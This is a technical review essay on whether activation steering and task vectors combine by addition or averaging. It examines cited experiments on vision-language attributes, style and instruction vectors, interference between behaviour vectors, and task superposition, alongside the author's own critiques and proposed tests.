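Real activations share a large common part. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, measured it in three models that generate both text and images. The average cosine similarity between two random text activations was 0.75, 0.36 and 0.51 in the three models. Rescaling and centering the activations reduced these averages to 0.17, 0.15 and 0.09. Often only a few entries of the vectors cause the high similarity. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a small number of "rogue" dimensions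 dominate the similarity between any two token representations in the language models it studied.

The difference between the correct and random sums is more informative than either number alone. On CLEVR it is 0.11 to 0.13 in IDEFICS-8B, 0.07 to 0.11 in Qwen2-VL and 0.06 to 0.09 in LLaVA. On GQA, where the sums work in all three models, it is 0.10 to 0.16. The difference roughly tracks accuracy, though across only six combinations of model and dataset. It probably understates how specific the vectors are, because a random sum often contains a correct attribute. Two different attributes drawn from five include at least one correct attribute 70% of the time, and two drawn from three always do. Subtracting the average of all the attribute vectors before comparing them, and leaving out random sums that share an attribute with the correct sum, would give a much cleaner measurement.

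Even a clean similarity score predicts behaviour poorly. *Steerable but Not Decodable* compared function vectors from different prompt templates for the same task and tested whether each vector worked on the other templates. After accounting for the task, cosine similarity explained at most another 1.1% of the variance in accuracy. The base Llama 3.1 8B model alone had 4,616 cases in which similarity was above 0.80 but accuracy was below 40%. Vectors with low similarity can also have similar effects. In one of Zeng and colleagues' models, the text and image vectors for "clean" against "dirty" had a similarity of only 0.01, yet the text vector had 89% of the image vector's effect on generated images.

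As further evidence from inside the model, Shi and colleagues disabled each attention head in turn, measured how much the model's output scores changed, and listed the ten heads whose influence the injection altered most. The lists for the sum and the extracted vector shared seven heads. However, any vector that makes the model answer "yes" or "no" might affect many of the same heads, and the paper doesn't report the overlap for random sums, which would be the natural comparison.

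They also found that a word such as "red" has nearly the same representation in a single-attribute prompt as in a compound one. The cosine similarity is near 0.9, compared with about 0.3 for mismatched words. They interpret this as a sign that the compound task is a superposition of its parts. But a word's representation would probably be similar in most short prompts, whatever the task, and the comparison doesn't include the last token, where the task vectors come from.

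### What a single attribute could achieve

Shi and colleagues found that each single-attribute vector performed about as well as ICL on its own questions, but they don't report how any single vector scored on the compound questions. With a color vector that made it ignore shape, a model would answer a "red cube" question correctly whenever the color was wrong or both attributes were right. It would score 75% if each attribute matched half the time, independently of the other, or if half the correct answers were "yes" and the rest were split equally between a wrong color and a wrong shape. The summed vectors average 66% in IDEFICS-8B.

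A single vector might do even better, because the query already names both attributes. The shape vector comes from prompts such as "cube → yes", so it could encode the general task of checking whether a description fits the picture. If so, that task would already cover both attributes when the query is "red cube". The model would combine them while processing the words, and adding a second vector would contribute nothing.

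*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that color and shape vary along independent directions in three vision-language models, which suggests that models have the structure needed to combine visual attributes. But those directions represent concepts such as "red" and "cube", whereas a task vector should represent a task such as "answer a question about color". Task vectors may not be additive even if concept vectors are.

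The random sums are evidence against the strongest version of this explanation. If every attribute vector carried the same instruction, it wouldn't matter which two were added, but in IDEFICS-8B it clearly does. On GQA, a random pair always includes at least one correct attribute and still scores only 0.21 to 0.37. But a wrong vector might lower the score, so these results don't show what the correct one would score alone.

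### Weighted sums for diagonal positions

In a related experiment, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, extracted function vectors for "above", "below", "left of" and "right of". The query names a reference object but not the relation, and the model has to name the object that stands in that relation to it. They then tested combinations of the four vectors on new diagonal relations such as "above left".

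The weights come from one example of the diagonal relation, much as in Kang and colleagues' analogy experiment but without the softmax or the trained adjustment. With $p_t$ as the probability that the model gives to the correct object when vector $v_t$ is injected, the composed vector is

$$v = \sum_t \frac{p_t}{\sum_{s} p_s}\, v_t$$

The weights add up to one, so the part that all four vectors share is counted only once. For "above left", the vectors for "above" and "left of" should get most of the weight. Both raise the score of the object in the upper left, and each also raises the score of a different wrong object, so the correct object should score highest.

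On 1,000 problems, the composed vector scored 45.1% in Qwen3-VL-4B, against 28.7% for ICL with four examples. In OpenFlamingo-4B, an older model, it scored 16.8% against 8.1%. Both are large improvements, but ICL is a weak baseline here because neither model does the task well from examples.

Each synthetic image contains five objects besides the reference object, so guessing among them would give 20% accuracy. If the four diagonal positions each hold one object, as the design suggests, a model with a perfect "above" vector would score 50% by picking at random between the two upper objects. Qwen3-VL's 45.1% is below that, so it doesn't show that the model used both directions. Like Shi and colleagues' study, this one lacks a comparison with the best single vector. Counting each type of error would also help, because a vector that works only as "above" should produce the upper-right object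 about as often as the upper-left one.

Fu and colleagues mention that a fixed mixture, half "above" and half "right of", might work even better. They left it out because they wanted the model to infer the combination from an example. The fixed mixture would be a more direct test of the narrower question of whether the vectors add, because it uses no example of the diagonal relation.

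## Combining vectors for instructions and styles

In the visual experiments, a model usually had to satisfy both conditions in a one-word answer. Researchers have also combined vectors that shape whole passages, such as one for writing in German and one for being brief. This work varies how strongly and at which layer each vector is injected, both of which the function-vector experiments mostly held fixed.

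### Vectors made by subtraction

Most of these vectors come from contrasting pairs of prompts. An early version is the in-context vector, introduced by Liu and colleagues in 2023. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024) describes this family of methods. The experimenter takes pairs of demonstrations, one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't, and subtracts their activations. The vector is either the average of the differences or their principal direction (the one along which they vary most). The average is

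$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

Adding such a steering vector should strengthen the behaviour, and subtracting it should weaken it. What the two prompts in a pair share, including most of their format, cancels out, so a plain sum of steering vectors largely avoids the double counting that affects sums of function vectors.

Some instructions may require subtracting a vector rather than adding one. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) computed vectors by comparing requests with and without an instruction. The vector for avoiding a certain word promoted that word, so the paper instead computed a vector for including the word and subtracted it, which had the intended effect.

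### One merged vector or several separate ones

*Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots, 2024) compared the two ways of combining vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat. It tested them on five behaviours, including myopia, which means preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Each test question had two possible answers, and the score was the share of answers that matched the behaviour.

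They first searched for the coefficient at which each vector worked best alone. At layer 15, four of the five vectors could both raise and lower the score, while the sycophancy vector had almost no effect. They then combined all five into one vector by summing or averaging them, with or without these coefficients, and added or subtracted the result. In a separate experiment, they injected each vector at its own layer and scaled all five by the same coefficient.

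| Behaviour | Coefficient when added / subtracted (layer 15) | Merged at layer 15 | Own layer | Injected separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopia | 2 / 1 | Substantial effect, but one combination reversed | 11 | About as strong as alone |
| Wealth seeking | 1 / 2 | No substantial effect | 12 | About as strong as alone |
| Sycophancy | 2 / 5 | No substantial effect | 13 | No effect |
| Agreeableness | 0.5 / 1 | No substantial effect | 14 | Weaker, and reversed at low strength |
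| Anti-immigration | 1 / 0.5 | Mostly reversed | 15 | Weaker, and only at low strength |

Separate injection clearly did better, and at a global coefficient of 1 or −1 it lowered the model's accuracy in predicting ordinary text by only a couple of percentage points. But the two experiments differed in injection strength. A mean of five vectors gives each one a fifth of its weight, so agreeableness, which worked best at 0.5, entered the weighted mean at 0.1. The weighted sum kept every vector at full strength, including the useless sycophancy vector with its large coefficients. Van der Weij and colleagues tried 81 global coefficients between −2 and 2 for separate injection, but did not test such a range for the merged vectors. Some of the merged vectors may have failed simply because they were too weak or too strong.

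Stolfo and colleagues cited this result as their reason for injecting vectors separately and didn't test a merged vector. In Phi-3 Mini, they combined vectors for output format with one for length. They also combined a vector for lowercase text with the subtraction of a vector to exclude a word. They injected each vector at the layer where it had worked best alone. In both combinations, the model followed both instructions more often than it did without steering. They tested steering for word inclusion only by itself, so it is unclear whether that instruction combines with others.

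Without any written instruction, single format vectors raised accuracy from about 10% to about 30% in the four models tested. As the length vector's weight rose from 0 to 5, 10, 20 and 40, Phi-3's description of a movie plot shrank from 324 words to 228, 203, 81 and 23. Neither combination involves much conflict, since a lowercase text can avoid a given word as easily as any other text. Stolfo and colleagues expect more trouble when instructions conflict.

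A later comparison doesn't favour separate layers. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, combined pairs of vectors for writing styles, such as using similes or writing like a children's book. A language model graded each style and the coherence of the text from 0 to 100. The style scores below are averages over the two styles:

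| Method | Qwen2.5 7B: style | coherence | Llama 3.1 8B: style | coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Sum after removing overlap | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Mean of the tuned vectors | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Mean of equal-length vectors, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Mean of equal-length vectors, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

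Every method scored 16 to 40 points lower on style than the vectors did alone. Only the equal-length means reached the study's coherence threshold of 75.

Steering strength probably explains much of the difference in coherence. Subbiah and colleagues had tuned each vector to express its style as strongly as possible while the text stayed coherent, so adding a second vector at full strength can easily make the text incoherent. The equal-length method didn't use these tuned strengths. With two styles, it in effect adds each direction once at the average length of a steering vector. The first three rows also share some of their data, because the second and third methods fall back to separate layers whenever the two vectors' best layers differ.

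Results worsened as more styles were added. With four vectors, most methods produced no net expression of the styles on email and summary tasks. However, outputs from the equal-length mean became more coherent as styles were added, probably because its total coefficient stayed fixed, so each vector's share fell from a half to a quarter.

### Overlap, strength and layer

Combined vectors can interfere because their directions overlap, they push the hidden state too far together, or they are injected at the same layer when it suits only one of them. Overlap is the easiest of these to calculate. If two vectors have length 1 and cosine similarity $\rho$, adding both moves the hidden state by $1 + \rho$ along the first vector's direction, while adding the first and subtracting the second moves it by $1 - \rho$.

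In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) combined vectors for seeking power and for coordinating with other AI systems in Llama 2 7B Chat. The two vectors had a similarity of 0.87. If they were equally strong, adding both would push 1.87 times as far along the coordination direction as the coordination vector alone, and subtracting the power vector would leave 0.13 of that push. With the coordination vector at full strength, adding the power vector cut the coordination score to about half its peak, and subtracting it cut the score to about a fifth. The drop from subtracting looks like cancellation. The drop from adding is more surprising, because both vectors push the same way, and it suggests that the sum overshoots the range in which a stronger push still raises the score.

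They then measured interference more generally. They varied the strengths of two vectors from −2 to 2 and calculated how much one trait's score changed when only the other vector's strength did. (The exact measure is a standard deviation, averaged over the first vector's strengths.) They also tried setting the hidden state to a target instead of pushing it by a fixed amount:

$$x' = x + (t - u \cdot x)\,u$$

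Here $u$ is the direction of the trait and $t$ is the target position along it. This method limits overshooting because a hidden state already close to the target moves only a little. Stolfo and colleagues used nearly the same rule for their format vectors. The following table shows the interference with wealth seeking, which Ogasawara and colleagues paired with vectors that varied widely in their similarity to it. In the "setting" column, they set wealth seeking first and the other trait second.

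| Second vector | Cosine similarity | Adding | Setting | Setting, overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Coordination | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Myopia | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

Less similar vectors interfere less, but only by about a quarter, and most of the interference remains even when the vectors are almost at right angles. Setting the position cuts interference by about half or more in every row, and removing the overlap then changes almost nothing. Overlap matters more for other traits. Averaged over the ten most similar pairings, interference is 1.51 with plain addition, 0.98 with setting the position, and 0.83 when the overlap is also removed. On this evidence, controlling the strength helps more than making the vectors orthogonal, though the second vectors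 also differ in ways other than their similarity to wealth seeking.

Overlap can matter even with one vector. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that a vector for nervousness also made a model more careless, with an effect 18% as large as its effect on nervousness.

In many experiments, researchers choose each vector's strength separately and don't adjust it when they combine the vectors. A baseline in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) multiplies every vector by 3.0, a value chosen for its performance on single behaviours, and injects the sum at layer 10. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) injected two personality vectors at a time into Qwen3 8B, each at the maximum strength tested. Both traits stayed strong in 64 of the 171 pairs, and one trait dominated in 67. In the other 40, both traits fell by more than 20 points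 out of 100.

All 40 of these failures involved two traits that the model rarely shows without steering. This may be weak evidence about the vectors, because a trait that the model already shows by default can survive even if its vector does nothing. The study also didn't test random vectors of the same length for comparison, so the second vector may have done damage merely by being large. It tested pairs at only one strength, so we don't know how many of the 40 would have worked at a lower strength.

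Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, adjusted the strength of each plain sum, choosing the largest value that kept the text coherent. Sums of vectors for conversational tones such as "expert" and "concise" still became less effective as more tones were added. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering raised the average score on a 0–10 scale by 1.95 points for one tone, 0.66 for two and 0.27 for three. Some tone vectors opposed each other, with a similarity of −0.45 between "concise" and "expert", and others overlapped, with a similarity of 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". The vectors also differed in length, by a factor of up to 2.8 in a set of personality traits, so one could dominate a sum.

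The paper's own method rotates the hidden state towards the wanted traits, which keeps its length constant apart from an optional boost. Its gains on tones also shrank, from 2.31 points with one tone to 0.88 with two and 0.57 with three, so an overly long hidden state can't be the whole explanation. Part of the decline may come from the grading. Each tone appears equally often in the sets of one, two and three tones, so the model's average score without steering should be the same for all three sizes. Instead, it rises from 3.80 to 5.22, which leaves less room for improvement.

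The effect of layer choice is harder to isolate. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) found that language vectors worked best early in the network and conciseness vectors nearer the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, they used layer 6 for language and layer 14 for conciseness. At the latest layer tested, language steering almost never worked at any strength. Merging the two vectors into one would therefore put at least one of them at a layer where it works less well, even if they didn't otherwise interfere.

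When each vector was added at its own layer, the model could answer briefly in another language. One of the paper's successful examples, about vaccines, is short and on topic but contains the ungrammatical German "Kein Infektion: Kein Krankheit". In all four models tested, the combination scored lower on average than a written instruction to do both. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues attribute its uneven results to a slight overlap between the two vectors at late layers. This explanation seems doubtful because the vectors are added at early and middle layers, where the overlap is close to zero, unless the overlap develops as later layers process them.

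Another experiment in the same study added a third attribute, whose vector shared a layer with the conciseness vector. The study therefore merged two of the three vectors, and the combination still beat written instructions in all four models. Two vectors can evidently share a layer when that layer suits both.

None of these studies appears to vary placement while holding strength fixed. A cleaner test would use two vectors that each work at either of two layers. The experimenter would inject their sum at one layer, then at the other, and then split the vectors between the layers, using the same range of strengths each time.

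### A style has many tokens in which to appear

Success with styles is weak evidence that sums of function vectors will work. Stolfo and colleagues inject their vectors at every token, so each vector can affect the text at many points. A response can contain a simile in one sentence and a rhetorical question in the next, and a grader will find both styles even if no single token reflects both vectors. But the sum of a first-letter vector and a capitalization vector must produce "H" in a single step, and later tokens can't correct a mistake.

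In longer text, a small disturbance can also build up into repetition or nonsense, because the model reads its own output as it continues. One-word answers avoid this problem. Some of the low coherence scores may come from this buildup, and those scores would be weak evidence about whether the same vectors would combine for a single token.

The experiments by Van der Weij and colleagues are the closest to the function-vector setting, because their model answers with a single letter or word. But each question tests only one behaviour, so a good result shows that a vector still works when the others are present, not that two vectors jointly determine an answer. Questions with four options could test whether they do. For myopia and wealth seeking, one option would show both behaviours, one only myopia, one only wealth seeking, and one neither. If the two vectors combined, the model should choose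 the option showing both behaviours more often with both vectors than with either alone.

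## Averaging task vectors gives a mixture of answers

If the average of two task vectors is injected into a model, the model tends to split its probability between the answers to the two tasks. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reports this result in Llama 3 8B. The paper studies what it calls task superposition, a model's ability to perform several in-context tasks in a single step.

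### Prompts that mix several tasks

The prompts contain 20 examples of each of three or four tasks, in random order, followed by one query. In one set, the four tasks are to add two numbers and give the sum in digits, English, French or Spanish. For "91 + 83", Llama 3 70B gave the answer in digits a probability of 0.52 and each of the three answers in words a probability between 0.11 and 0.22. All other outputs together had a probability of about 0.02.

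Two of the other sets are more useful for thinking about composition (the queries here are illustrations):

| Task set | Query | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the first number, copy the second, or add them | 34@25= | 34, 25 or 59 |
| Give the first or last letter, in lower or upper case | table | t, T, e or E |

Xiong and colleagues ran 100 prompts per set of tasks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B. In every set, each model gave at least two tasks a non-negligible median probability. The models rarely split the probability evenly, even though the examples were divided evenly among the tasks. In the set with two copying tasks and addition, nearly all the probability went to the three right answers. In the set of letter tasks, all three models gave the last letter a probability near zero, in upper or lower case, and a fairly large share went to outputs that fit none of the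 four tasks.

The cause may be spelling rather than the mixture. A common word like "table" is often a single token, so the model has to recall its letters. A prompt with only last-letter examples would separate the two explanations. Newer models may also do better, since these three are several generations old. When a prompt mixed six arithmetic tasks, larger Qwen1.5 models usually had more of the six correct answers among their six most likely outputs.

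A model can behave this way without seeing mixed prompts in training. Xiong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to retrieve one of eight characters from a string, with a single retrieval task per prompt. They then gave it prompts that mixed examples of two tasks. Its output probabilities roughly matched each task's share of the examples, so an even split gave each answer a probability of about half.

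### Vectors from mixed prompts

To get a task vector, Xiong and colleagues averaged the hidden state of the last token over 100 prompts, each with 60 examples and a query. They took the vectors from the layer where injecting them worked best on single tasks. This was layer 14 of Llama 3 8B for copying and adding, and layer 19 for translating numbers into French, German or Italian.

They also extracted vectors from prompts that mixed tasks, and projected all the vectors onto two axes. The three single-task vectors in each set form a triangle. Vectors from prompts with equal numbers of all three tasks lie near its center. Vectors from prompts with only two of the tasks lie roughly on the line between the corners for those tasks, at a position that corresponds to the proportion of each task in the prompt.

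The plot can't show how close a mixed vector is to the weighted average. Its axes come from linear discriminant analysis, which picks the directions that best separate groups of points. The hidden states have 4,096 entries, and a mixed vector could be far from the average in directions the plot leaves out. Measuring the size of the difference between the two vectors would show how close they are.

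There is a plausible reason for the mixed vectors to lie in between, though. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* extracts one vector per example by letting the last token read only that example and the query. In Gemma 2 2B, a weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the function vector of the full prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, deriving the task vector in a simplified transformer with linear attention as a weighted sum over the demonstrations. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of the $n$ examples belongs to task 1 and the rest to task 2. If $u_i$ is the vector of example $i$ and all examples count equally, then

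$$v_{\text{mix}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i \approx \lambda v_1 + (1-\lambda)\, v_2$$

The examples don't count equally in practice. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* finds that the function-vector heads attend more to later examples and to examples that fit only one task. An example like "34@34=34" fits both copying tasks, so it should count for less than "34@25=34". Each prompt in that paper has one underlying task, so applying its result to mixed prompts is my inference.

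### Two meanings of a mixture

A hidden state between two task vectors could also represent uncertainty about which single task the prompt demonstrates. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* supports this reading in small transformers trained on a few tasks, such as predicting the rolls of one of three biased dice. Early in a sequence, the hidden state is a weighted average of the three task vectors. As more rolls appear, the weights closely follow the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each die given the rolls so far.

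The weights also affect the output. When the researchers replaced the task part of the hidden state with a randomly weighted average, the model's predictions moved towards the matching mixture of the three dice. The mismatch, measured by KL divergence (which is zero for identical distributions), fell from 0.11 to 0.03. For sequences generated by Markov chains, it fell from 0.23 to 0.06, but only to between 0.14 and 0.20 when the task vectors were assigned to the wrong tasks.

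The evidence from pretrained models is observational. Vectors were built for three personas in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the model was then shown statements by one of them. The weight on that persona's vector rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128 statements.

These sequences each come from one task, whereas Xiong and colleagues' prompts contain several, so the tasks should be weighted differently in the two cases. Suppose each example follows the true task 99% of the time and a rival task 1% of the time. After 31 examples of one task and 29 of the other, anyone who assumed that a single task produced them all would favor the majority task by $99^2$ to 1, or about 9,800 to 1. The small GPT-2 model didn't switch this sharply, even though each of its training prompts contained only one task. Its probabilities followed the proportions of examples from each task, which fits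 a sum over examples better than a posterior over single tasks.

### Injecting an average

Xiong and colleagues then built the mixture themselves from two single-task vectors:

$$v_\lambda = \lambda v_1 + (1-\lambda)\, v_2$$

They replaced the hidden state of the final "=" with this vector in prompts that contained only a query, and averaged the output probabilities over 100 queries for each value of $\lambda$. They did this for two pairs of tasks, copying the first or second number and translating a number into German or Italian. Both answers became likely for each pair. For German and Italian, the two answers were usually the top two outputs, although irrelevant outputs together had a large probability.

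Mixed prompts put less probability on irrelevant outputs than averaged vectors did, and the probability of each answer changed more linearly with $\lambda$. Xiong and colleagues conclude that averaging vectors is enough to produce task superposition but doesn't fully explain it.

Both differences would arise in a very simple model. Suppose each vector at full strength raises the score of its own answer by 6, and these effects scale with the vector's weight and add up. Suppose also that without any increase, the two answers have a weight of 1 each and all other outputs have a combined weight of 20. Since a score increase of $s$ multiplies an output's weight by $e^s$, the probabilities are:

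| Vector | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | 95% | under 1% | 5% |
| $0.75v_1 + 0.25v_2$ | 79% | 4% | 17% |
| $0.5v_1 + 0.5v_2$ | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| $v_1 + v_2$ | 49% | 49% | 2% |

Averaging halves each vector's effect on its answer's score, so other outputs become more likely. The response to $\lambda$ is also S-shaped, because a linear change in scores produces a nonlinear change in probabilities. In my example, a vector with 75% of task 1 makes answer 1 about 20 times as likely as answer 2, not three times. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports similar S-shaped curves in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the number of examples grows, and finds that injecting a steering vector shifts them. My numbers are made up and I wouldn't put much weight on them, but they do show that effects on scores can be perfectly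 additive even when the response to an average is imperfect.

The scoring method may also distort the translation results. In the prompt experiments, Xiong and colleagues calculate an answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens. Number words in German and Italian often take several tokens. If the vector experiments use the same calculation, an answer that starts correctly and then goes wrong counts as irrelevant. Scoring only the first token, as Todd and colleagues did, would show how much of the irrelevant probability comes from such answers.

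### Why an average can work where a sum fails

At equal weights, the average points in the same direction as the plain sum but is half as long. Write the two vectors as $c + a_1$ and $c + a_2$, where $c$ is what they share. Then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(v_1 + v_2) = c + \tfrac{1}{2}(a_1 + a_2), \qquad v_1 + v_2 = 2c + a_1 + a_2$$

The average avoids the plain sum's double counting of the shared part $c$, but it halves each task's own part, $a_1$ or $a_2$. If the compound task's vector were additive, it would be $c + a_1 + a_2$, which equals neither the average nor the sum.

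When injection replaces the hidden state, the sum's greater length reduces the relative effect of the layers that follow. Because the state is rescaled before each layer, the next component of the network computes the same output $m$ from $2h$ as from $h$. The result is $2h + m$ after a sum and $h + m$ after an average, so the component's contribution relative to the state is half as large after a sum. The later layers, which have to find the number to copy or translate, start with the same disadvantage. A sum could therefore fail in the same setting where the average works, and the last row of the table above is probably too optimistic for this kind of injection.

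Adding a function vector to the existing hidden state has a milder version of this problem. A fair comparison would test a range of coefficients and report, for each one, the probabilities of both single-task answers and the compound answer.

### Two likely answers are not a composed answer

With the query "34@25=", an average of the two copying vectors should make "34" and "25" likely. Addition also uses both numbers, but raising their probabilities does not make its answer, "59", more likely. This is consistent with Xiong and colleagues' projection, where addition has its own corner of the triangle and mixtures of the two copying tasks lie near the opposite side.

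Their way of describing superposition makes the same point. They treat the model's output, as a rough approximation, as a weighted sum over tasks:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) \approx \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{output} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})\, P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

If no single task favors an output, this sum gives it almost no probability, whatever the weights. A mixture therefore works for compound tasks that accept either of two answers, such as a country's capital or its currency, but fails for those that apply one task to the output of another.

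Xiong and colleagues do say that a model can produce the composition of two tasks alongside the tasks themselves, such as a sum written out in another language. But their prompts contain 20 examples of exactly that compound task, so the model isn't composing it from separate demonstrations. (Mixing simple and compound examples brings its own difficulties: *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that attention patterns for the two kinds of query were very similar on a task the model handled badly.)

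Longer answers also show the difference between a mixture and a composition. Xiong and colleagues report that after the first token, the model tends to settle on a single task. They call this generation collapse and treat it as an obstacle, but a mixture should behave this way within one answer, because once an answer has started in French, only a French continuation makes sense. In a composed answer, both tasks have to affect the same output.

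### The letter-and-case tasks would suit a parallelogram test

The four letter tasks fit a two-by-two grid, with the choice of letter on one side and the choice of case on the other. The parallelogram sum for one corner is

$$\text{Last-Upper}^* = \text{Last-Lower} + \text{First-Upper} - \text{First-Lower}$$

For "table", the vectors on the right should produce "e", "T" and "t", and the composed vector should produce "E". This would test whether the choice of letter and the choice of case combine, which the capitalize-first-letter experiment on lists does not test.

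All four tasks accept the same queries, and each answer is one character. When a word's first and last letters differ, the four answers are also distinct, so a wrong answer among them shows which change failed. If the starting task is First-Lower and the word begins with "t" and ends with "e", an answer of "e" would mean that only the letter changed, "T" that only the case changed, and "t" that neither did. The component vectors could also be scored alone on Last-Upper without extra data.

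The grid also allows a sharper test of averages. The diagonals of a parallelogram cross at their midpoints, so if the four vectors form one exactly,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{First-Lower} + \text{Last-Upper}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{First-Upper} + \text{Last-Lower})$$

If averaging simply mixes the two tasks, injecting the left side should make "t" and "E" likely, and injecting the right side should make "T" and "e" likely. But if the four vectors form a parallelogram, the two sides are the same vector, so the model must respond identically to both. Clearly different responses would mean that the vectors don't form a parallelogram and that letter and case interact enough to affect the output. If both averages gave all four answers similar probabilities, that would be good evidence for additive parts.

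Near-zero probabilities for last letters are the main obstacle. If a model can't give the last letter even from unmixed examples, two of the four vectors will be useless. The experimenter could switch to the first and second letters, or look for a newer model that can do all four tasks.

Nobody appears to have published this test on task vectors. Xiong and colleagues limited their vector experiments to the number tasks. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* uses several letter-and-case datasets, but its parallelograms connect words with letters rather than tasks with other tasks. Many of its letter tasks fail, which the paper explains by noting that many words share a first letter, so no fixed offset can lead from each of them to that letter. This explanation wouldn't apply to task vectors.

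Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, come closer to having the necessary vectors. They extracted vectors for 91 tasks, including copying a word, converting it to uppercase, forming its "-ing" form, and doing the last two in sequence ("run" to "RUNNING"). Those four tasks form a grid like the one above. They used similarity between vectors to predict when a model learns a compound task during training, with an average $R^2$ of 0.68 to 0.84 depending on the model. The vectors therefore contain some information about how tasks are related, but similar vectors needn't form parallelograms.

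The parallelogram test does succeed on the weights of specially trained networks. Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026), in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, studied functions that generate alternating sequences such as "5 42 5 42", each defined by its two numbers. They trained a network's starting weights so that it could learn any such function in a single update, then treated all the weights of each adapted network as one long vector. Adding the vectors for 1 and 5 and for 2 and 6, then subtracting the vector for 2 and 5, gave a working network for 1 and 6 without any training on that function. This worked much less reliably in networks with random or ordinary pretrained starting weights. Language models get no comparable training on letter-and-case grids, and their task vectors are activations rather than weights, so this result is only a weak reason to expect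 the letter test to succeed.

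## Tasks whose rule depends on the input

A prompt that contains both "a → A" and "B → b" can demonstrate a single compound task, switching the case of a letter. Unlike in the mixtures above, each query then has only one right answer, and the query determines which of two simpler rules applies. Dong, Jiang and colleagues tested whether one task vector can trigger such tasks in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. They extracted each vector from demonstrations of the compound task instead of adding vectors, and most of the extracted vectors failed. A composed vector is supposed to approximate the extracted one, so in these cases it would have no working vector to approximate.

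### Joining a mapping and its inverse

Dong and colleagues built these two-way tasks, which they call bijection tasks, by joining a one-to-one mapping with its inverse. For example, the joint English-French task turns "hello" into "bonjour" and "bonjour" into "hello". They extracted and injected task vectors much as Hendel and colleagues did, replacing the final arrow's hidden state, with ten examples in each extraction prompt. These are the accuracies for Llama-7B, with averages calculated from the other rows:

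| Mapping | Forward: ICL | vector | Reverse: ICL | vector | Joint: ICL | vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase, uppercase | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English, French | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| English, Italian | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| English, Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Present, "-ing" form | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
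| Present, past | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Present, past participle | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Singular, plural | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Unweighted average | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

Letter case gives the clearest evidence. The model switches case perfectly when given examples, and a vector for either direction alone works well, but the joint vector scores only 0.55. Dong and colleagues report that it can produce the right letter but fails to distinguish between uppercase and lowercase. They chose the injection layer with the highest accuracy, so a badly chosen layer can't explain the failure.

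The other rows are harder to interpret because ICL also gets worse on the joint tasks. On the present and past tense, ICL scores 0.52. A model that always formed the past tense would score about 0.49, assuming that half the queries require the past tense and that it gets all the others wrong. Llama-7B therefore barely does this task from examples, so the vector's score of 0.33 is weak evidence about vectors. The "-ing" task is the best evidence after letter case, with 0.80 for ICL and 0.41 for the vector.

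Dong and colleagues describe the joint vectors' results as near-random, with 50% as chance, although six of the eight scores are below 0.50. A more useful comparison is half the average one-way score, which is what a vector that carried only one of the two rules would average on the joint tasks. By the same calculation as above, that is 0.43 for the forward rule and 0.42 for the reverse. The joint vectors average 0.42, so they do about as well as if each carried only one rule.

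Two tasks are exceptions. The vector scores 0.98 on copying a letter (ICL 1.00) and 0.73 on antonyms (ICL 0.83).

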